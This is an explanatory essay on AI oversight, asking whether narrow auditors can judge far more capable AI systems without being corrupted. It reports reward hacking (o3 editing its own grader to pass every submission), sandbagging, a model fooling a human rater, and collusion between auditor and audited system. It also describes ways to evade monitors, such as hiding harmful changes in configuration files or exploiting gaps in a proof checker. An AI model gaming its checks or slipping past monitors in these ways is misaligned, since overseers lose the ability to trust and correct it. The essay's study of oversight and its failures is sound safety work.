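# Can narrow AI auditors stay incorruptible while overseeing a far more capable system?

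## The proposal, and what it would mean for an auditor to be incorruptible

An AI auditor is a program that judges another AI system's work for people who cannot check it all themselves. AI companies already rely on such programs because their AI agents act faster than any human team can read the results. Most current auditors are large general-purpose models. One proposal would replace or supplement them with much smaller systems that can do one kind of checking and little else, and that have no goals beyond the case they are checking. Supporters hope that such an auditor would be too limited to have plans of its own, leaving a more capable system nothing to corrupt.

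The proposal involves three roles. The *principal* is the person or institution the auditor works for, such as a developer or a regulator. The *audited system* is the highly capable AI whose actions or outputs need checking. The *auditor* examines them and returns a verdict. To get an auditor with no agenda, the proposal accepts a wide *capability gap*, meaning that the audited system far exceeds the auditor in general ability, even though people usually want an inspector who knows at least as much as the party under inspection.

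Suppose a company's large AI system submits 10,000 changes to the company's software every day, and ten of them are harmful. One might switch off a security log, and another might copy passwords to an outside server. A small auditor reads each change and either passes it or blocks it before it takes effect, and no human looks at the changes that pass. Passing every change would be the right decision 99.9% of the time but would let all ten harmful changes through, while blocking every change would also stop the company's work. For an auditor between these extremes, its usefulness depends a lot on its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless changes that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, it blocks about 100 harmless changes a day, ten times the number of harmful changes submitted.

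### Where the idea comes from

The auditor's role owes most to Eric Drexler, who has long argued that people need not package advanced AI as a single agent. Drexler made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and traces the idea to a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), divides any large project into four tasks. Generative models compete to propose plans and to criticise them. Humans choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents execute the chosen plan piece by piece, within a budget and a schedule. Other specialised systems oversee the work by monitoring spending, milestones and legal compliance, and report to humans, who can revise the plan.

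Drexler's overseers are specialists, but his scheme doesn't require them to be weak. In an earlier essay on "open agencies", he warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles. In his January 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure. He bases trust on bounded tasks, separate roles, and enough variety among the parts to make collusion difficult. So the idea of making an auditor safe by limiting its capabilities does not come from his scheme.

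Part of the proposal comes from a worry about regress. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* (2022), Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo proposed "supervised delegation" as a middle way between AI as a tool with fixed functions and AI as a fully autonomous agent. A delegate can work out what a person wants and act on it flexibly, but has no lasting goals outside the tasks the person gives it. Tallinn and Ngo thought delegates would stay trustworthy only under continuous evaluation, at first by their users. They expected users to eventually fail at this, because the more sophisticated a system's behaviour is, the harder it is to tell whether anyone intended that behaviour.

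At that point, on their account, AI has to help with the supervision. People can use an AI-based tool, such as a model that has learned to imitate human ratings, or they can delegate the supervision to another AI. Delegating raises the question of who supervises that AI, and a narrow auditor is attractive because it might end the chain of supervisors. If the last supervisor is closer to a tool than to a delegate, people still need to test whether it works, but they don't need to monitor its intentions.

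*High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out the limits most plainly. It describes several kinds of "limited AI". A "myopic" system has only near-term aims, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. A narrow system has a particular set of abilities. It might, for instance, help with safety research without understanding human psychology well enough to deceive anyone. An unambitious system may have picked up strange aims, but it can satisfy them without much trouble.

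Karnofsky treated AI "checks and balances" as a separate hope from limited AI, then combined the two by suggesting that a group of AI checkers could include some limited systems, which would be less dangerous but also less capable. A powerful system would then have to deceive both the humans and an assortment of weaker systems with different weaknesses. He also explained why a specialised checker might report what it finds. A general system with its own aims might notice a security hole and keep quiet until the hole became useful. But a system whose training rewards only finding and patching holes does better by revealing one than by doing almost anything else.

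Karnofsky did not think the matter settled. Auditors with ambitious aims of their own might serve those aims best by staying silent about the worst problems they find. He also guessed that AI without built-in limits would eventually be more powerful, so developers would stay with limited AI only if they chose to be cautious. At least one recent design includes some limits. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes audit agents that are deliberately simpler and more constrained than the main model. Some of their checks are fixed rules, such as confirming from a log that the main model called no forbidden software interface. Others involve reasoning about context and intent, which is a much less narrow task.

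The difficulty with the proposal is that an auditor limited enough to be harmless may be unable to tell a password leak from a routine update, while one with enough general understanding to do so may be something the principal has to worry about too. The proposal needs an auditor that is both capable enough and harmless, and whether one can exist probably depends on the kind of work under review.

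### What "incorruptible" means

A verdict can depend on three things: the evidence *e* about the case; everything else the audited system says, *m*; and the auditor's own stakes *s*, meaning whatever the auditor gains or loses by its verdict. Write the verdict as a function:

v = f(e, m, s)

The auditor is incorruptible if, for every body of evidence *e*, any two messages *m* and *m′*, and any two sets of stakes *s* and *s′*,

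f(e, m, s) = f(e, m′, s′)

The equality means that only the evidence affects the verdict. Many AI models give different answers to the same input, and for them the equality applies to the probability of each verdict.

In the software example, *e* is the code that will run, plus the results of any tests the auditor carries out. The message *m* includes remarks such as "a senior engineer has already approved this", whether they appear in the covering note, in a code comment, or in the large system's reply after a block. The stakes *s* might be a reward in training for agreeing with human reviewers, or the chance that the company will switch to a more lenient auditor.

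The border between *e* and *m* needs some care, because a covering note also tells the auditor what a change should do. Without that information, the auditor may not be able to judge whether the code does it. The auditor can test the code against a sentence like "this function deletes expired sessions", so that sentence can count as evidence about the change's purpose. The sentence "this function is safe" only states a conclusion, with no description of the function that the auditor could test.

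This definition is demanding because it covers every possible message. An auditor that has withstood a thousand attempts at persuasion has not met it, since a more capable system may still find one that works. Testing can show that an auditor is corruptible, but showing that it is incorruptible requires an argument from how it is built. For example, a program that never receives *m* cannot respond to it.

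The definition also shows a gap in the original hope. Having no plans addresses *s*, because an auditor that wants nothing beyond the present case is hard to bribe or threaten. It doesn't address *m*, because a small language model could have no ambitions and still believe what it reads. Karnofsky's essay borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, relying only on interviews or work trials. The child in that story is the principal, but a child auditor would also be easy to fool, even without any schemes of its own. To resist persuasion, an auditor must also be limited in what it can take in or in what it can treat as a reason.

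### Two further conditions

An auditor that always blocks changes, or always passes them, is perfectly incorruptible. To be useful, an auditor must also be competent, which means it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones with few misses and few false alarms.

Hand-written checking programs, which involve no machine learning, show most clearly that an auditor can have one of the two properties without the other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI audits, considers such an auditor. The program shares no model family or training data with the AI agent it checks, because it has neither. But it checks only what its author wrote it to check. If its author misunderstood the task in the same way as the person who configured the agent, the program will approve the very mistakes it should catch.

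According to the same analysis, even this auditor may receive its data by the same route as the audited agent. If both read a company's records through a connector that returns only part of them, the auditor reasons correctly about incomplete records. That fault is accidental, but an audited system could produce the same effect on purpose. The last condition is therefore that the auditor has evidence the audited system did not shape.

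Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which a human watched through a camera and rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The picture misled the human, who judged it reasonably and was neither biased nor open to a bribe.

No auditor can meet this condition completely, since the audited system writes what the auditor reviews. But the principal can control everything between the change and the auditor, including whether the auditor sees every file, who wrote the tests, and whether the auditor reads the code or a summary of it. Human reviewers face the same problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of how AI agents behave under light supervision, points out that a human who judges independently may still receive only a compressed summary that the agent produced.

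### Four kinds of failure

When a harmful change gets through, the remedy depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Definition | In the software example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | A wrong verdict that nobody induced | The auditor does not recognise an unusual way of copying passwords | A better auditor |
| Manipulation | Changing a verdict by argument, framing or control of the evidence | The auditor blocks a change, then passes it when the large system promises a later fix | Cutting off the explanation, or gathering the evidence independently |
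| Capture | A lasting tilt towards the audited party, which incentives or dependence produce | The company has dropped two strict auditors for slowing work down, and the third is lenient | Changing who selects and rewards the auditor |
| Collusion | Cooperation between auditor and audited system against the principal | The auditor recognises the leak and passes it as part of a joint strategy | Separating the two, or replacing one of them |

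Manipulation and capture are easy to confuse because both make an auditor lenient. One way to tell them apart is to run the case again without the audited system's explanation. If the auditor goes back to blocking, the explanation caused the leniency. In Rohit Krishnan's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an AI auditor changed its verdict to "compliant" in one case in eight after the audited model explained itself. Krishnan compares this with the capture of human auditors by the firms that pay them, but on these definitions it is manipulation. A captured auditor would be lenient even if the audited model gave no explanation.

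A harder case to classify has features of both error and manipulation. Suppose the designers of the small auditor never thought to have it inspect configuration files, and after many blocked changes the large system starts putting its harmful instructions there. This is manipulation by control of the evidence, because the large system induced the wrong verdicts by steering its changes towards the gap. It resembles error because the large system offers no argument or inducement, and the auditor would have passed the same file from anybody.

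The classification matters in practice because a developer can estimate ordinary error in advance by testing the auditor on old changes, but that estimate no longer holds once the large system finds a gap in what the auditor checks. If the auditor catches nine in ten harmful changes and sees ten a day, the developer might expect one a day to slip through. A system that has found the gap can send all ten through it. The auditor has then been beaten, but it is still incorruptible in the strict sense, because its verdicts depended only on the evidence.

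### What developers use now

In late 2026, the auditors that developers depend on are very different from the small one in the example. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual procedure, in which a separate AI model reads transcripts of what an agent did and flags suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge. This kind of monitor reviews actions that the agent has already taken, whereas the auditor in the software example can stop a change before it takes effect.

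Checkers are also rarely separate from the systems they check, at least in what developers publish. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public agent artifacts and found only four that clearly showed an independent validator, though many described tests, critics or judges. A validator that shares the agent's model, context, evidence and objective can have the same blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new, and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

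The narrow auditor is therefore still largely a proposal. Most experiments on AI auditors have tested general models, and how much we can infer from them about a narrow auditor depends on its design. If a plausible excuse sways a large general model, it may well sway a small language model that reads the same excuse, perhaps more easily. But we can infer almost nothing from that result about a program that never receives the excuse.

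## Narrowness: judging work that the auditor could not do

A narrow auditor has to judge work that it could never have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI can do this safely. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they consider schemes in which some AIs read the thoughts of others and report on them. Would the monitors be "smart enough to understand all of the possible tricks", they ask, and also "dumb enough that we don't need to worry" about betrayal by the monitors themselves? They add that if people can't get one AI to do good work, more AIs are unlikely to help, and mostly make the scheme's failure point harder to see. (They also expect capable AIs to collude, which is a separate argument.)

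The dilemma concerns two thresholds. The first, *d*, is the lowest ability at which an auditor catches what the audited system hides. The second, *h*, is the lowest ability at which the auditor itself becomes dangerous. A safe and useful auditor exists only if *d* is below *h*. A more capable system is probably better at hiding things, which raises *d* but leaves *h* unchanged. So suitable auditors could exist for this year's systems but not for next year's. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate either threshold.

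The dilemma as stated treats ability as a single quantity, but a chess engine beats every human at chess and can't do anything else. An auditor would presumably be dangerous because of general abilities, such as planning or persuading people, whereas catching a password leak takes skill at one task. The proposal could work if an auditor can be very good at its task while having little general ability.

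### Is checking easier than producing?

People who hope for such an auditor usually assume that checking work is easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Proof checkers are the extreme case, since a small program can confirm a proof that no human could have found. Some software is also easier to check than to write. Anyone can confirm that a sorting function returned the same items in the right order without knowing how the function works.

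But those checks establish that the work does what it should, and an auditor also has to establish that it does nothing else. Suppose a login function works correctly except when the username is one particular string of twelve letters, which gives the user full control of the system. The author only had to choose a string. A tester who tried every possible string, at a million a second, would need about 3,000 years. Reading the code is much faster if the auditor recognises the suspicious condition, but the author can disguise it. Producing work with a hidden fault could therefore be easier than finding the fault. Whether the author or the auditor has the advantage depends on the task, and can be measured.

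### Ratings for auditors and for the systems they check

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They call the first side Houdini and the second the Guard, corresponding to the audited system and the auditor. Every model plays both roles, against every other model, and receives a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If the auditor's rating is E_G and the audited system's is E_H, the auditor's chance of winning is

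p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An auditor 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model also has a general rating, *g*, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It is an imperfect measure of intelligence, as they acknowledge, but it allows them to ask how much skill at a particular game a given amount of general ability buys. They model the relation as three straight pieces:

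- E(g) = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for differences in general ability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, the player has mastered the game and more general ability adds no skill, which is why two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

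They first tried the model on a counting game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three pieces, levelling off once the models had found the best strategy, which is to say 1, 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. A program of a few lines that moves first and follows this strategy will beat a superintelligence every time. This is the ideal situation for a narrow auditor, because the capability gap stops mattering once a small system reaches the ceiling of a task.

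The results for the four oversight games are less tidy. The last column of the table gives the projected chance that oversight succeeds when the audited system's general rating is 400 points above the auditor's. At that gap, voters would prefer the audited system's answers about ten times in eleven.

| Game | What the audited system tries to do | Effect of more general ability | Projected success |
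| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Both sides improve, the auditors faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against an opponent who argues the other side | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Both sides improve, the audited system much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | The auditor improves, the audited system hardly does | 9.4% |

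The 51.7% success rate in Debate is close to no oversight, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the other games, the auditor fails about nine times in ten.

These are projections from fitted straight lines with no ceiling, and the one for Backdoor Code deserves some suspicion. In that game, the attacking model had to alter a competition-level Python program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on an input of the attacker's choice. The researchers then removed all comments, which were the attacker's easiest way to talk to the auditor, before the auditor looked for hidden functions. One of GPT-4o's backdoors got past all but three of the auditors. Overall, though, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded 50% success against the weakest auditors.

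Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no better hidden. An attacker's success rate is the share of its backdoors that work, multiplied by the share of working ones that go undetected. If the second share stays at 30%, raising the first from 40% to 100% raises the success rate from 12% to 30%. It can't go higher than that, whereas a straight line would keep rising. But these backdoors were simple, sat in a single file and were often obvious to humans, and a far more capable system might well learn to hide them better. The 10% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

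The slopes matter more for the narrow proposal than the percentages do. In three of the four games, general ability helped the auditor more than it helped the system under audit. That is encouraging for anyone who plans to use a highly capable auditor, but bad news for the narrow proposal, which withholds general ability from the auditor.

### Chains of auditors

One response to a wide capability gap is to cross it in steps. A trusted weak auditor checks a slightly stronger system, which, once trusted, audits a stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to check. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes the gap at each one smaller but creates more opportunities to fail.

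The arithmetic is easiest when a point of general ability buys one point of skill on both sides. Let *D* be the whole gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *b* the head start that an auditor has over an audited system of equal general ability. The overall chance of success is then

p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))]^n

With a gap of 800 points and a head start of 400, one auditor succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two 25%, and a chain of four about 33%, but longer chains do worse. Without the head start, one auditor succeeds 1% of the time and a chain of two slightly less often. Engels and colleagues also concluded that, in general, chains help when the game favours the auditor and a single step is best when it favours the other side. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step for larger gaps.

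A chain addresses the first half of the dilemma but gives up on the second, because it does not keep the auditor narrow. In the four-step example, the last auditor is only 200 points below the system it checks and 600 above the auditor at the bottom. People trust it because a weaker auditor checked it, not because it is too limited to cause harm. Winning one of these games means catching one attempt, which does not show that a model will be honest when it becomes the auditor. The product is also valid only if the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues point out that in practice errors may carry over from one step to the next.

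### Can training lift an auditor above the curve?

The models in these games were general-purpose models following instructions, with no special training as auditors, so the fitted lines show how much skill comes with general ability by default. A specialist can perform far above such a line, as chess engines do. An extra 400 Elo points of skill at the task multiplies the auditor's odds of winning by ten, whatever its general ability.

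Chess makes this possible because its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and an engine can play millions of games against itself. For software changes, a developer can create something similar by planting faults in ordinary code, since whoever plants a fault knows where it is. That should produce an auditor that is very good at finding the kinds of fault people thought to plant. It is much less certain that the skill would carry over to faults that a far more capable system invents, and nobody can supply labelled examples of faults that have never been caught. Engels and colleagues suggest, based on the Debate results, that an agent specialised in oversight might hold up against extremely persuasive opponents, but they did not train one to test this.

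Specialised training also doesn't make a model narrow, and the proposal needs an auditor with the specialist skill and little other ability. If a developer fine-tunes its largest model on planted faults, the model becomes a better auditor but keeps nearly all of its general ability, so nearly all of the original reasons for worry remain.

### Catching misbehaviour in transcripts

Outside these artificial games, AI models already audit real records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on having other AI models do much of the reading. METR warned in its report that these models were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of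 view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how good such auditors are. They used METR transcripts of AI models attempting technical tasks, which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. They tried two models from METR's earlier study of the same data, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two more, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit under METR's original prompt.

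An auditor of this kind can be more or less strict, so its detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (a model cheating to get a high score on its task) and about 80% of the *sandbagging* (a model hiding what it can do).

Those are good results, but the conditions favored the auditors. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. The case took little skill to catch because o3 had also written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. The sandbagging was harder to see, and it typically came from models that researchers had told to sabotage the task, with the instructions then edited out of the reasoning. The auditors were also often more capable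 than the models they checked. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than o3, whereas a narrow auditor would be far less capable than the system it checks.

### What a 5% false-positive rate costs

Suppose an auditor matched the better of those results on the software company's changes, with 98% as a generous reading of "nearly all". Of 10,000 changes a day, ten are harmful and 9,990 are harmless:

- harmful changes caught: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8
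- false alarms: 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5

So the company gets about 10 real alarms and 500 false ones a day, which means fewer than one in fifty is real. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would need about eleven full-time people, who would have to stay alert while dismissing almost every alarm. At the 80% detection rate for sandbagging, there would be just as many false alarms, and two harmful changes would get through every day.

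The imbalance comes almost entirely from how rare harmful changes are. Raising detection from 98% to 100% would add one catch every five days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the rate in the study. A company can reach that rate by making its auditor less strict, but the auditor then misses more harmful changes. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

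That second use has a limit as well. If an auditor has detection rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*, and flags a share *q* of all cases, the true share of bad cases is

(q − f) / (t − f)

A small mistake about *f* hardly matters when 20% of cases are bad, but it ruins the estimate when only 0.1% are, as in the software company. If the company believes its false-positive rate is 5% and the real rate is 5.1%, its estimate of the number of harmful changes will be roughly twice the true number.

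The rarity of harmful changes is a reason to want a narrow auditor. A fixed rule such as "no change may send the password file to an outside address" could have a false-positive rate close to zero, because almost no legitimate change does that. A company could run many such rules and might still get a manageable number of false alarms, but the rules, like any hand-written check, would miss harms that nobody had thought of.

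### When no test gives the answer

Whether a model edited its own grading function is a question of fact, but people would also like AI to judge questions that no test settles, such as which of two plans for making AI safer is better. If AI systems produce much of the safety research, an auditor that can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good won't help people choose what to pursue.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability with 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. *TASTE* includes only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable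 5, chose it 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range that guessing would produce.

Some of the failures look like correctable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to in the scoring guide. When the question was removed, they scored 17 points higher on the 18 affected pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs from different questions, so better prompts and models could close a good part of the gap.

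When Baig and colleagues showed the models some of the researchers' past preferences, only a few models improved. In their justifications, models often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. These examples were given in a prompt, and training might work better. But a specialist model trained on expert verdicts may still learn to predict the experts without learning to judge the work.

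A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected to its comparison of models with humans, because the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores and the models had not. Before those talks, the researchers' agreement was at about chance level. A member of the team accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. These objections weaken the claim that humans judge proposals better than models do, but they don't make an auditor with 60% accuracy useful. They may even worsen the prospects for such an auditor, because if experts agree only after discussion and only when they feel sure, there is very little reliable judgment to train or test it on.

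AI systems do far better when an experiment returns a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and let them design experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran before reporting the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got about 2.3 times as much from its computing budget as the best human expert, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Anthropic also found that the best method its AI agents devised for reducing deception in a model outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

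In safety research, then, models seem to be better at producing work than at checking it, the reverse of the usual premise. This is probably because the models in both studies could test their work by experiment, and only had to keep trying until the score went up. A narrow auditor at the software company can likewise run a change and see whether it sends a password outside the company. But if the large system proposes a redesign of the company's security whose flaws would take years to appear, the auditor has no test to run. A small auditor would probably choose between that plan and a rival no better than the general models chose between proposals.

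## Formal checking: auditors that ignore persuasion

Mathematicians already use auditors roughly like those the proposal calls for. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its centre, the *kernel*, checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it can do nothing else. It receives no reward for accepting a proof, and it applies the same check whether the file comes from a professor or a hostile superintelligence. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer has to do the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

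### How a small program checks a long proof

Suppose an author has a proof *p* of statement A, and a proof *h* that A implies B. Lean treats *h* as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, so the author can write *h(p)* as a proof of B. The kernel compares what *p* proves with what *h* takes, and if they differ even slightly, it rejects the whole proof. A long proof is a large expression built from nested pieces like *h(p)*. The kernel works outwards from the smallest pieces to determine what the whole expression proves, then compares that with the theorem the author claimed.

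A cleverer author doesn't make any of these steps harder. The author can use any software to find the proof, even an untrusted AI, because the kernel checks the result anyway. Comments in the file never reach the kernel. In the notation used earlier, the verdict depends only on the evidence *e*, because the kernel receives no *m* or *s*.

In principle, a proof's size is no obstacle to checking it formally. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Anthropic asked the blogger to look at the proof, and had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores after the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. Checking the proof took a lot of hardware but no insight into number theory.

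### Three AI proofs

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed the proof before understanding it because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through the argument.

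On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. These papers too came with Lean proofs. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in a running time that grows far more slowly than anyone had expected. Lean could confirm the theorem, but people mostly wanted to know whether their encryption was still safe, and answering that took a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current US standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical.

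Four days later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. One counterexample refutes it, and the Lean proof supplies one. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such "exotic" spheres, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) lists this among the results that the Lean proof leaves out. The papers contain another route to a counterexample, which has no Lean proof yet. Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind that route, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it might therefore be nonsense.

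### When the checker has a bug

A kernel is a computer program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple number sequence. The kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited a missing check, which let a malformed expression through. An independent checker called nanoda did make that check, but a week-old version of it had a different bug that let the same file through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

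Here the evidence got through a gap in the kernel's checking, without any persuasion. The same happens with the large system that hides its instructions in configuration files, and strong AI is good at finding such gaps.

Lean's developers fixed the bug within about an hour of the report, and have since made the same trick much harder. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) recommends running all of them. One, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share that bug.

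Anybody can rerun the check later with other kernels, without asking the author. This matters for the exotic spheres because OpenAI's published settings leave the nanoda kernel switched off, as Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) points out. The official Lean manual describes a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The principal writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, in case the file contains malicious code, and checks outside the sandbox that the finished proof proves the principal's statement.

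### Checking by random questions

Lean can only check a proof that is written out in full, and for some claims the full proof would be impossibly long. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, avoid this problem by letting the auditor, called the *verifier*, question a *prover*. The prover may lie and can have unlimited computing power. The verifier has limited computing power, but it can pick random numbers that the prover cannot predict.

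The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, shows how this works. Suppose a function at the software company decides whether to grant a request. Let x₁ be 1 if the request comes from outside the company and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the requester has a key. The company wants only people with keys to get in, which would be two of the four possible cases. The large system's code also lets in anyone inside the company without a key. This polynomial describes the code, with 1 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse":

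g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ + x₁x₂

Its values over the four cases add up to 3, but the large system claims that they add up to 2. The verifier could add up four values, but forty inputs would give about a trillion cases, so suppose the verifier can work out g only once.

All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101, so −38, for example, becomes 63. The prover first sends a polynomial in one variable, X, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then draws a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at that number, which removes one variable from the problem. In this example, the verifier draws 40 and then 7.

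| Step | Honest prover, claiming 3 | Lying prover, claiming 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prover sends a polynomial | 2 − X | 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 1 = 3, as claimed | 1 + 1 = 2, as claimed |
| Value at the random number 40 | 63 | 1 |
| Prover sends a polynomial for the second variable | 62 + 40X | X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 62 + 1 = 63, as required | 0 + 1 = 1, as required |
| Value at the random number 7 | 39 | 7 |
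| Verifier works out g(40, 7) = 39 | Accepts | Rejects |

The liar passes every check until the last. Its first polynomial has to be wrong, because the correct one adds up to 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line and the true one agree for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might draw. Any other draw leaves the liar defending a new false claim. The same thing happens in the second round, and the last check then exposes the error unless one of the two draws landed on a number where the false and true lines agree.

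The chance that a verifier accepts a false claim is the *soundness error*. Here it is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With *n* variables, a polynomial of degree at most *d* in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, it is at most

nd / p

For forty variables, degree 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, that comes to about 5 in 10¹⁷. The prover's ability doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same however wide the capability gap is. Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

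Strictly speaking, this verifier isn't incorruptible, because a prover can make it reject a true claim by sending nonsense. But the prover has only a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted, which is the error that matters to a company worried about harmful changes. This guarantee holds only if someone has turned the question into a polynomial and the verifier can work out that polynomial's value at one point by itself. The verifier also only checks whether the total is 3, and the company still has to decide whether 3 is acceptable.

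### Debate before a weak judge

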